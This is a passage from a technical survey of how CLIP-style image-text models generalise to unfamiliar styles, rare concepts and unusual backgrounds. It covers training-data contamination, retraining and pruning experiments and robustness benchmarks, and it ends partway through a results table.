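Radford's team also looked for test images that were in the training data. They trained a separate network to recognise near duplicates and applied it to 35 test sets. Nine had no detectable overlap, and the median overlap was 2.2%. The largest estimated gain in accuracy from duplicates was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. Country211 tests whether a model can tell which country a photograph was taken in. More than a fifth of its images had a duplicate in the training data, but this raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. The captions of those duplicates often didn't mention the place.

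The researchers couldn't check how many duplicates their detector had missed among 400 million images. More importantly, searching for copies doesn't show whether a style was new to the model. If the training data contain thousands of other pencil drawings, a test drawing with no duplicate still comes from a familiar domain. The retraining experiments address this problem, called domain contamination. OpenAI never released its training set, so outsiders can't count the drawings in it.

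A high score on ImageNet-Sketch could mean that the model generalises to a new style, or that it learned the style from other drawings in its training data. The low score on MNIST is easier to interpret because the developers searched the training data for similar images and found almost none.

### Robustness by type of change

ImageNet-R and ObjectNet change many things about an image at once. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) studied some of these changes separately. They used ImageNet-X, which labels what is unusual about each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, such as the object's colour or size. They compared 83 CLIP models, 32 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. For each factor, they measured whether a model did better on the affected photographs than its overall accuracy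 would predict.

CLIP models did better than the other classifiers on six of ten factors: unusual colour, shape, texture and subcategory, and objects that are smaller or larger than usual. They did worse when the object had an unusual pose or was only partly visible. Unusual backgrounds made no clear difference.

CLIP is weak on pose despite its lead on ObjectNet, a test set known for odd viewpoints. That lead doesn't establish that CLIP handles rotated objects well, because ObjectNet also varies the background and uses different photographs. CLIP could also choose among ObjectNet's own class names, which raised its accuracy by 2.3 points.

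The source of the training data mattered more than its size. Models trained on LAION, the open web collection, did better on unusual shapes but worse on unusual poses than models trained on OpenAI's data. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION image-text pairs all followed the same trend line. A larger sample from the same source seems to raise accuracy without changing which kinds of photograph are relatively hard.

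Tu and colleagues also used pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. CLIP models were more likely than other classifiers to classify these pictures by shape, which may help explain their success with drawings, where most texture is missing. Size alone doesn't explain this preference, since the larger of two models trained on the same 80 million pairs relied on shape less. Fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened the preference for shape, and fine-tuning at a higher image resolution weakened it further.

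The researchers then tested whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. An earlier study, which mainly used models trained on OpenAI's data, had found CLIP well calibrated. But models trained on the 80-million-pair subset of LAION were worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

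To remedy this, the researchers divided all of a model's scaled scores by one number, chosen to fit half of ImageNet's validation photographs. This changes the model's confidence but not which label scores highest. Afterwards, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including on shifted test sets. But every image in these calibration tests had a correct label among the options, so the result doesn't extend to cases like the suitcase X-ray, where no label fits.

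Tu's team tested whether a low score for the best-matching label can identify images whose class isn't among the labels. Among CLIP models trained on data from the same source, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at detecting such images. At equal accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data detected them better than models trained on LAION on three of the five test sets. Fine-tuning on ImageNet improved classification but sometimes made detection worse.

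### Features of robust models

Crabbé's team looked for differences inside the encoders by comparing 16 robust CLIP models with less robust models of the same architectures. Some of the less robust models were the same CLIP models after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Others were trained only on ImageNet images, with class labels or captions.

In many of the robust models, a few coordinates of the image encoder's output were far larger than the rest. The researchers call these outlier features and detect them with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the coordinates after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Kurtosis is about 3 for 512 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and replacing one of them with 30 raises it to about 200.

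Most of the robust CLIP models had a kurtosis well above 3, and no model trained only on ImageNet did. When the researchers gradually blended a robust model's weights with those of its fine-tuned version, kurtosis and effective robustness fell together. The fine-tuned models kept some of their robustness even though they had no outlier features left. Outlier features can therefore be a sign of robustness, but a model without them may still be robust. They also may not cause robustness, since both could result from large and varied training data.

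The robust models' features also encoded many different human concepts, with several concepts sharing a feature. This richness does not explain their robustness, because CLIP models trained on ImageNet images with captions had similarly rich features and typically lost more than half of their accuracy on the shifted sets. Crabbé and colleagues attribute the richness to learning from language.

### Concept frequency

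The tests so far mostly show common objects in unusual ways. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* covers rare concepts, using models whose training data are public so that the researchers could count the concepts in them. They took 4,029 concepts from the class names and the nouns in captions and prompts of 27 test sets. They counted how often each concept appeared in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs, and examined 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators trained on those sets.

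Counting took three steps:

1. A program reduced the words of each caption to their dictionary forms and indexed them. A caption matched a concept of several words, such as "tropical kingbird", if it contained all of them, not necessarily together.
2. An image-tagging model called RAM++ went through the training images and marked which of the 4,029 concepts each one showed.
3. The researchers counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the image matched the concept.

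The third step matters because many captions don't match their pictures. The image and caption shared no concept in 5% of LAION-400M pairs and 36% of YFCC-15M pairs.

Accuracy rose with the logarithm of concept frequency for every architecture and training set tested. The same trend appeared in image-text retrieval and in ratings of generated images. These results are averages over groups of concepts with similar frequency. In some plots, accuracy dipped slightly for the most frequent concepts.

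To test rare concepts, the researchers collected 130,000 web images of the 290 least frequent ones, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and named the test set *Let It Wag!*. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for stronger models. Among the high-capacity ones, each additional point on ImageNet was associated with 1.58 additional points on *Let It Wag!*. Three versions of Stable Diffusion also failed to draw many of the rare concepts, such as the ocarina, a small wind instrument.

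The accuracy gap between ImageNet and *Let It Wag!* could partly reflect how hard the concepts are to recognise, as well as how rare they are. The main study compares different concepts, and rare concepts differ from common ones in other ways besides rarity. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small brown snakes, so it might be hard to recognise however many photographs a model had seen.

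The researchers ran two controls. In the first, they took a training set of 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the relation with frequency remained, so near copies of test images can't account for it. But this control leaves the difficulty of the concepts unchanged. In the second, they examined models trained on 30 million synthetic images and captions with a different distribution of concepts, and found the relation again. This is better evidence against the objection, to the extent that the synthetic data has different rare concepts.

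Concept frequencies in the four web datasets used for the CLIP models correlate between datasets at 0.63 to 0.97, so largely the same concepts are rare in all four. The datasets therefore add less independent support than four unrelated datasets would.

A more direct test keeps the concepts the same and changes the data. Radford's team did this on a small scale in 2021, training one model on YFCC photographs and another with the same architecture on an equally large sample of their own web data. Average zero-shot accuracy across all test sets was almost the same (29.6% and 30.0%), but it differed widely on specialised ones. On flower species, the YFCC model scored 48.6% and the web-data model 21.7%. On car models, they scored 3.8% and 10.9%. The team speculated that amateur photographers upload many flowers and birds, while cars are more common in the web data. They didn't count the examples,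 and the photographs may also differ in quality, but how hard the flowers are to recognise can't explain the difference. Together with the synthetic control, this makes it likely that a concept's frequency in the training data has a causal effect on accuracy, though the size of the effect for a given concept remains uncertain.

### Satellite images, tissue and paintings

Some test images come from cameras and instruments whose images are less common on ordinary web pages. The table gives 2021 results for ViT-L/14, one of the largest CLIP models, first with text labels alone and then with a linear classifier trained on the model's features.

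| Task | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | With trained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes (Food101) | 92.9 | 95.2 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50.3 | 92.5 |
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 59.9 | 98.2 |
| Tumour tissue in microscope images (PCam) | 58.8 | 85.8 |

Text labels work almost as well as a trained classifier on photographs of food. They do much worse on satellite images, even though the encoder's features contain nearly all the information needed to classify them. On EuroSAT, even a classifier trained on one labelled image per class beat the text labels. The 58.8% score on the tissue task is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between its two answers. As with MNIST, these low zero-shot scores largely reflect how poorly the text labels match the images. A hospital that relied on text labels alone would get much worse results than the quality of the model's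 features suggests.

Paintings are a different case, because museums and their visitors have put many of them on the web. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2021 models on 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. When the models matched the works with short summaries of their descriptions, the best one ranked the correct match first 83% of the time. The best result for naming each work's style, using labels such as "an artwork in Baroque style", was 46%. Always answering "Baroque" would have been right for about 23% of the works with a recorded style.

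Many of the errors were between related styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, where the boundary is partly a matter of convention. But Asperti and colleagues also found that larger ResNet-based models were much better at matching summaries and no better at naming styles. A plausible reason is that captions usually describe what a painting shows and mention its style less often. If so, the models do poorly because they saw too few style names in training, rather than because the paintings are unfamiliar.

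### Detecting synthetic images

Developers often keep CLIP fixed and train a small classifier, called a head, on its features. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) did this in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* to tell real photographs from generated ones. They used OpenAI's 2021 encoder, which is older than the generators that made many of their test images. They measured mean average precision, which is high when a detector ranks generated images above real ones. A random ranking would score about 0.5 on the test sets discussed here.

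Two heads used the same encoder but were trained on different datasets. The first was trained on CNNSpot, whose generated images come mostly from an older type of generator called a GAN. It scored 0.96 on new images from CNNSpot but 0.52 on SynthCLIC, a new set with images from recent diffusion models. The second was trained on SynthCLIC and scored 0.92 on SynthCLIC's test images, but only 0.42 on the same CNNSpot images.

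The SynthCLIC head had learned to give high "synthetic" scores to clean, well-framed, polished pictures and low scores to pictures that looked like documentary photographs or instant film. This rule didn't carry over to GAN images, which are often small and full of visible defects and so tended to score lower than real photographs. In one analysis of the transfer to CNNSpot, the head gave the real image a higher "synthetic" score than the generated one in about nine of ten comparisons. An error this consistent means that the features did separate the two groups, but the head scored them in the wrong order.

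Willi and colleagues also trained one head on all their datasets without changing the encoder. It scored 0.88 on CNNSpot, 0.87 on SynthCLIC, and 0.93 on a separate collection of images from 21 generators. Like the CLIP head, a conventional detector trained only on SynthCLIC, without CLIP, did much worse on CNNSpot, where its score dropped from 0.98 to 0.49. Most of the failure therefore comes from the narrow data used to train the head, and the score of 0.42 is weak evidence that the encoder can't represent unfamiliar images.

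## Retraining experiments that control what the model has seen

Retraining can show whether a model generalises to a new style or learned that style from drawings on the web. Researchers choose the training set, train a model from scratch and measure how its accuracy changes when certain images are left out. This is expensive, so most of the results below come from models much smaller than those now in use.

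### Data, loss or language

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in the size of its training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions, the contrastive loss and the use of text labels at test time. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested which of these differences causes CLIP's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on shifted images beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. Size was already an unlikely cause, because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

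To isolate the effect of captions, the team needed images that had both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, and the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. This text contained the class name in 94% of cases. They trained one ResNet-50 on these image-text pairs with the contrastive loss and another on the same images with class labels. The first reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the second 48.7%, but neither was more robust than the other relative to its ImageNet accuracy. Both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the contrastive model from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

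A second experiment kept a varied set of images and removed most of the language. The researchers first trained an encoder on the images of YFCC-15M alone, using SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and trained an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose text named exactly one class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

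Fang's team also tried over a hundred ways of wording the text labels, some with random words around the class name. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's predictions with random guesses has the same effect. Several other contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet's images.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images. Captions help indirectly, because developers can use them to collect varied images without labelling them. This conclusion seems to conflict with the theory that richer captions make a contrastive model more robust. Adding tags and descriptions to the Flickr titles raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.2% to 31.5%, but accuracy on sketches only from 2.6% to 2.7%. This is a weak test of the theory, because Flickr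 text often describes little of what is visible (one photograph of a rocking chair is titled "Silent Rocker"), and because so few sketches were classified correctly that a difference in robustness would be hard to detect.

The training distribution is also a broad explanation for robustness. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' summary, Thao Nguyen and others mixed web datasets in 2022 and found that a mixture's effective robustness lies between those of its sources. Adding a second source can therefore lower effective robustness. But each source already contained many styles, so these experiments couldn't show whether the robustness came from varied photographs or from drawings.

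### Removing the closest training images

CLIP's accuracy might depend partly on how closely its training data resembles the test images. Its accuracy on test sketches rises from 35% to 69% as their similarity to the nearest training image increases. This is only a correlation, and sketches with near copies on the web may also be more conventional and therefore easier to recognise. So in 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images and trained CLIP again.

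Researchers started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without its near duplicates, removed 50, 100 or 150 million image-text pairs, and trained models on the rest. When they removed the images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch first, accuracy on sketches fell much faster than with random removal. Removing the least similar images first made little difference. A model trained on 100 million pairs chosen for their similarity to six ImageNet test sets had an average accuracy of 50.7% on those sets, the same as a model trained on all 200 million.

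The team tested the same models on handwritten digits and house numbers to check whether the images most similar to ImageNet's were just better training images for any purpose. In several cases the pattern reversed, and removing the ImageNet-like images improved accuracy. Similarity to the test set therefore matters apart from the general quality of the images.

Cuts this large also remove many images that aren't close to any test image. For a more precise experiment, the researchers used ImageNet's training set as a yardstick. It consists almost entirely of photographs, and classifiers trained on it do badly on sketches. If CLIP still did well after training on data with nothing closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's own images, close matches couldn't be the main reason for its success. The procedure for ImageNet-Sketch was as follows:

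1. Embed the test sketches, ImageNet's training images and the LAION images with the image encoder of an existing CLIP model.
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar ImageNet training image. Its cosine similarity becomes the limit for that sketch.
3. Remove every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch is above the limit.
4. Repeat this for all 50,889 sketches.
5. Add ImageNet's training images to the remaining data, with captions such as "a photo of a violin". Each sketch now has the same nearest-neighbour similarity to both training sets.
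6. Train a new CLIP model from scratch.

In symbols, with $s$ for cosine similarity, $T$ for the test set and $D$ for ImageNet's training set, the rule removes a LAION image $x$ if

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in D}s(t,z)\quad\text{for at least one } t\in T$$

Suppose the ImageNet image closest to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The rule removes every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6, which probably includes most of the similar violin drawings and perhaps a few drawings of cellos. A pencil drawing of a wizard with a similarity of 0.45 stays, unless it is too close to another test sketch.

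The table gives the accuracy of the retrained models in per cent. All of them had ImageNet's images added to their training data.

| Training data | Pairs removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
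| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. An ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would get only about 14% of them right, so the retrained CLIP model was still about 30 points ahead. For each of the four photographic test sets, the rule removed fewer than 400,000 pairs, and accuracy changed by less than 1% of its value. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar images don't explain most of CLIP's performance, and they credited the scale and diversity of its training data.

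The rule makes the nearest neighbours equally close, but it doesn't equalise how many images lie just below the limit. After pruning, LAION still contained 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was above 90% of the limit, while ImageNet contained 131,000. The experiment also relies on CLIP's own measure of similarity, so a close match that CLIP scores as less similar stays in the training data. The team repeated the similarity calculation for ImageNet's images with a larger CLIP model, and the two sets of values correlated at 0.80 to 0.93. Two CLIP models may miss the same matches, though, so an encoder trained differently would have been a better check.

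### Removing a whole style

The wizard drawing in the example suggests a larger gap in the 2023 experiment, whose rule removed drawings close to a test image but left other drawings in place. The researchers acknowledged this and explained that they had no clear definition of the domain they would have to remove. For instance, a tattoo or a small sketch on an object in a photograph might or might not count as a drawing.

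In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) distinguish training images that copy test images from domain contamination, where other training images share the test images' style. To measure domain contamination, they labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. They judged by texture, so a picture with fine, realistic texture counted as natural even if edited, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand counted as ambiguous. Two other annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original labels on 93% of them.

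The team used 13,000 of these labels to train two classifiers on features from a CLIP encoder, one to recognise natural images and one to recognise renditions. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images each classifier accepted in a validation set were correctly classified. At these strict thresholds, the first classifier found only 41% of the natural images and the second only 35% of the renditions. The classifiers still found 57 million natural images, nearly all of them photographs, and 16 million renditions in LAION-200M.

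The researchers then applied the classifiers to the 2023 training set that had been pruned against all six test sets. Renditions made up 6.4% of its images with the strict thresholds and 11.8% with the default ones, or roughly 12 to 22 million images. Before pruning, the shares had been 7.9% and 13.9%, so most of the renditions remained. ImageNet's training set contains about 5,000 renditions with the strict thresholds and 15,000 with the default ones. The CLIP model trained on the pruned set had therefore seen over a thousand times as many renditions as the ImageNet classifiers had.

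To find out how much these renditions matter, the team trained CLIP models only on photographs and compared them with models trained on other datasets of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which contain images from the wrong domain. By the default thresholds, for example, almost 10% of ImageNet-R is natural images. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the cleaned test sets for models trained on 57 million pairs.

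| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, so the third row is a cleaner comparison. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point.

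The experiment didn't control which objects appeared in each set, so the photographs might lack some of the test classes. But this can't be the main reason for the drop, because the model trained on photographs did well on natural images of largely the same classes.

Models do learn something about drawings from photographs, since 17.8% is far above chance. When renditions were added to the training set, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. But renditions were much more efficient than photographs. On most rendition test sets, models trained on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random samples of the same size, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million pairs. Photographs alone therefore seem unlikely to close the gap at a larger scale, although current models are trained on billions of pairs, far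 outside the range tested.

### Why the two results are compatible

The 2024 paper says it directly challenges the 2023 conclusion, but the measurements don't conflict, because the two experiments removed different images from the training data. The 2023 experiment removed the drawings most like the test sketch of a violin, but kept photographs of violins and millions of drawings of other subjects. The model could learn what violins look like from the photographs and how drawings depict things from the other drawings. The 2024 experiment left almost no drawings in the training data, and accuracy dropped much further.

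Together, the results suggest that CLIP needs to have seen a style but can often do without close examples of the object in that style. The 2023 paper had raised this as an open question. The 2024 result refutes the stronger claim that CLIP's scale and diversity let it handle styles it has never seen. We can't work out how much each factor contributes by subtracting one study's percentages from the other's, because the studies used training sets of different sizes and different test sets.

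### Four training mixtures

Kempf and colleagues separately tested domain generalisation, the ability to recognise objects in an unseen style, and compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise new combinations of familiar objects and styles. Their images came from DomainNet, a dataset of 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough line doodles (Quickdraw). They reserved 15 classes for testing, including axes, bananas, penguins and saxophones.

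All the models were trained on captioned ImageNet photographs and DomainNet photographs of every class. The researchers varied the other styles across four training mixtures of similar size. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 15 test classes in each style, averaged over three training runs. The models had to choose among all 345 labels, so random guessing would score 0.3%. The last row is a separate reference run whose training data also included the test classes in the test style.

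| Training data | Sketch | Clip art | Painting | Infographic | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 20.3 | 34.1 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Photographs and the other styles | 30.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Photographs and 330 classes in the test style | 19.2 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Photographs, other styles and 330 classes in the test style | 28.1 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
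| The same, with the 15 test classes in the test style | 44.3 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 18.8 | 51.5 |

Adding images in other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, though the added images included no sketches. Clip art and paintings contributed most of this gain, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly lowered accuracy. For clip art, sketches were the most useful addition. Accuracy on paintings didn't improve with the other styles, perhaps because many paintings are as detailed as photographs. Training on related styles is what helps, rather than simply training on more styles.

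A large gap remains even for sketches, since the model that had also seen sketches of the test classes reached 44.3%. The researchers added those sketches in stages, from 5% to 100% of the available images. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line and peaked only when all of them were included, so a handful of examples wasn't enough to close the gap.

The same trends appeared with two other image encoders and with SigLIP's loss, where the score on sketches rose from 19.7% with photographs only to 26.1% with the other styles added. When the researchers replaced the ImageNet photographs with CC12M, the gain shrank to about three points (48.3% to 51.2%). CC12M already contains many sketches and clip art images, so the "photographs only" model trained on it wasn't limited to photographs.

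### Why seeing some sketches can hurt

Surprisingly, the model in the third row of the table, trained on photographs and on sketches of 330 classes, did no better on the other 15 classes than a model trained only on photographs. On clip art it did three points worse. Kempf's team suspected a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of 330 objects, the model can learn that sketches always show one of those objects. It would then score a sketch of an axe higher with one of those 330 labels than with "axe".

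The researchers tested this by replacing the sketches with others from ImageNet-Sketch, whose classes weren't among the 345 labels. The model still saw sketches, but none of those labels had an advantage. Accuracy on the test sketches rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when photographs were the only other style, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with all the other styles. In further runs that included both kinds of sketches, accuracy rose fairly steadily as the researchers removed classes that were among the labels.

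One possible explanation comes from the theory of the contrastive loss. If a model sees sketches and the word "axe" during training but never together, training pushes the score for the pair down. If it sees no sketches at all, training doesn't directly change that score. When the training sketches show only objects outside the list of answers, training lowers the scores of all the answers together, so their order changes little. This reasoning ignores how encoders generalise, but it predicts the pattern that Kempf's team found.

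The effect may also help explain why the 2023 pruning did so little damage. It removed the closest sketches for all of ImageNet's classes at once, so no group of labels kept a large advantage. Kempf and colleagues see that experiment as a likely case of compositional generalisation, though they say other factors could have contributed. When a web-trained model is used to label drawings, the risk is greater if the list of labels mixes objects people often draw with objects they rarely draw.

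### Comparison with supervised classifiers

Kempf's team repeated the experiments with classifiers trained on class labels instead of captions. These classifiers also benefited from additional styles and suffered from the same shortcut. A classifier trained on all the other styles but no sketches got 27.4% of the test sketches right. Adding sketches of the 330 classes lowered this to 22.2%, while adding sketches of other classes instead raised it to 30.1%.

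The paper describes CLIP as consistently better than the classifiers, but the raw accuracies are mixed. When the test style was missing from training, the classifiers scored higher on clip art (30.8% against CLIP's 27.4%), infographics, paintings and doodles, and CLIP scored higher only on sketches. CLIP led more regularly when training included part of the test style. On paintings, for example, it scored 34.6% and the classifier 28.6%. The paper bases its claim on plots of effective robustness, which take accuracy on photographs into account, so they needn't agree with the raw accuracies. In raw accuracy, captions gave no clear benefit for entirely new styles, which fits the 2022 finding that images matter more than language.

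### Doodles and shared circuits

None of the four mixtures produced useful accuracy on doodles of the 15 test classes. The encoder can process doodles in general. A model that had seen doodles of the other 330 classes recognised 50.7% of the doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of the doodles of the test classes.

The researchers first suspected the captions. DomainNet has none, so they had written their own from templates, and about half of these named the style ("a doodle of a dog"). The model did place doodles of dogs apart from other images of dogs, possibly because it had learned to match doodles with the word "doodle". A model trained with neutral captions ("an image of a dog") placed doodles closer to other styles, but accuracy on the test classes fell to 0.7%.

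They then looked for differences in the steps that lead to the embedding. For each class in each style, they estimated how much setting each neuron's output to zero would change the class's score. They kept the 10% of neurons with the largest effect in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. The resulting graph, called a circuit, roughly describes how the model recognises, for example, a dog in a doodle. They compared this circuit with the circuits for dogs in other styles, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1.

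Doodle circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 with those of other styles, while the average for the remaining styles was 0.268. Doodles also shared fewer important neurons with other styles, and their intermediate representations were less similar. Kempf and colleagues infer that a model generalises only if it processes different styles with shared circuits. A model with a separate circuit for doodles can't use what it learned about axes from photographs and paintings.

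This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation that rests mainly on one unusual style, doodles. They look so different from other images that this difference alone could cause both the separate circuits and the low accuracy. Infographics also had low accuracy and the next lowest circuit similarity (0.246), but they may just be hard to classify. Even when training included the test classes, accuracy on infographics reached only 18.8% with the other styles in the training data and 21.5% without them. A stronger test would train a model to share more of its circuits across styles and check whether accuracy on new doodles improves.

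### Larger models and other kinds of images

All these studies used small encoders, such as a ResNet-50 or a small vision transformer, and the largest training sets had about 200 million pairs. The 28 or so models in the 2024 study took around 8,000 hours of computation on a high-end graphics processor, and repeating the experiments at the scale of SigLIP 2 would take far more. The styles are also limited to drawings, paintings, doodles and graphics, so the results may not carry over to X-rays or satellite images, and they don't cover static.

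*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) avoids retraining from scratch by making an already trained CLIP model unlearn certain styles. It trains the model further on 595,000 ordinary image-text pairs, to preserve its general knowledge, and simultaneously on DomainNet images, with an objective that removes information about their style. The study then uses such models to test fine-tuning methods meant to preserve robustness, and finds weaknesses in methods that rely on the original weights. Unlearning makes experiments on larger models practical, but a model that has unlearned a style may still differ from one that never saw it. Traces of the style could remain, and the procedure could damage other abilities.

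Scientific images make it easier to control which combinations a model has seen, because researchers know which specimens they photographed. *MicroCLIP* (2026) trains a contrastive model on microscope images and text about the structures they show and the cell line (a population of cells grown in the laboratory from a common origin). The model correctly classified 98.46% of images like those in its training data, 67.70% of images where the structure and cell line were both familiar but their pairing was new, and 34.07% of images from new cell lines. The best general-purpose model scored 5.12% on the new pairings.

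These tests use different images and labels, so the sizes of the drops aren't strictly comparable. The order of the drops still fits the LAION experiments, where accuracy fell less for a new combination than for a new style. It differs from Kempf's result for sketches, where partial exposure didn't help. How well a model handles new combinations therefore seems to depend on which combinations are already in its training data and which labels it has to choose between at test time.

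## Tests with misleading images, missing labels and random words

Retraining shows what a model needs to have seen, but it takes a lot of compute. It takes less to test a finished model with inputs designed to mislead it, such as a polar bear on bare earth, an apple with the wrong word stuck on it, or a list of labels that lacks the right one. Because researchers choose these inputs expecting the model to fail, the tests can prove that an error exists and help find its cause, but they can't show how common it is in ordinary use.

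### Animals on unusual backgrounds

A model can learn to rely on spurious cues, such as the grass behind a cow or the snow around a polar bear. In 2024, Qizhou Wang and other researchers published CounterAnimal, a test set for this problem. Its photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and cover 45 of ImageNet's animal classes. The Common part shows the animals in typical surroundings, and the Counter part shows them in less usual ones, such as polar bears on dirt.

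CLIP does much worse on Counter images than on Common images. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that the ViT-B/16 model mislabelled 32.1% of the Common images and 46.6% of the Counter images. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 15.0 points for the larger ViT-L/14. Both teams doubt that backgrounds cause most of the gap. Agarwal's team also points out that CounterAnimal's split depends on CLIP's own accuracy. Such a split would gather images that CLIP often mislabels for any reason, so some gap would appear even if backgrounds had no effect.

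Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by removing the backgrounds. A segmentation program outlined each object in a photograph. The researchers kept one object, filled the rest with grey, cropped the picture around the object and enlarged it to full size. The gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, which suggests that backgrounds were not its only cause. That 6.5-point drop may overstate the effect of backgrounds, because cropping also removes differences in how large the animals appear.

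AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that also takes the object's outline as input, narrowed the gap even less, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP's input still includes the background.

Backgrounds clearly matter in other tests. For Waterbirds, researchers pasted water birds and land birds onto pictures of both kinds of landscape. On the combination of bird and landscape where it did worst, CLIP got 83.6% right with the background and 96.0% without it. To get the higher figure, Rubinstein's team used the correct label to decide which of the outlined objects to keep. When they chose the object without the label, accuracy reached only 86.8%. On CounterAnimal, using the label hardly affected the gap (8.5 points with it and 8.8 without).

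Agarwal and colleagues took a different approach and looked for the part of each picture that led CLIP to its answer:

1. The encoder divides an image into small square patches. The researchers group patches with similar embeddings into clusters, which often correspond to things such as grass, water or an animal.
2. They block the encoder's access to one cluster at a time and measure how much the cosine similarity with the predicted label falls. A large fall means that the cluster mattered.
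3. They compare the important clusters with an outline of the object. If the clusters lie mainly outside it, a wrong answer counts as background-driven.
4. For the other errors, a language model judges whether the predicted class looks like the true one.

Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors on Common and 7.26% on Counter. As a share of all images, they rose from about 2.0% to 3.4%, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the two parts. Confusions between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, made up 60.4% of the errors on the whole test set.

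This estimate is much lower than the 6.5 points from removing the backgrounds, probably because the two methods count different things. If unusual surroundings slightly lower the score for "jaguar", so that "cheetah" scores higher, the evidence for "cheetah" still lies on the animal. The method behind this estimate then counts the error as a confusion between similar classes, so it would miss many cases in which the background changed the prediction. Still, both methods attribute less than half of the gap to backgrounds.

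### Changing one thing at a time

Agarwal's team then built COVAR, a benchmark that varies backgrounds and other properties separately. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They made eleven altered versions of each of the resulting 33,000 images, with changes such as a new viewpoint, a different object size, a rotation or a crop. The table shows results for four of the 18 models they tested, with the share of background-driven errors in brackets.

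| Model | New background | And new viewpoint | And changed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2% (15.6%) | 26.1% (16.8%) | 25.0% (33.9%) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, high resolution | 57.6% (15.3%) | 27.3% (14.4%) | 31.8% (28.4%) |
| SigLIP 2, SO size | 63.3% (25.3%) | 34.1% (27.0%) | 36.9% (42.3%) |
| ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, high resolution | 65.2% (15.9%) | 36.7% (16.8%) | 39.3% (30.4%) |

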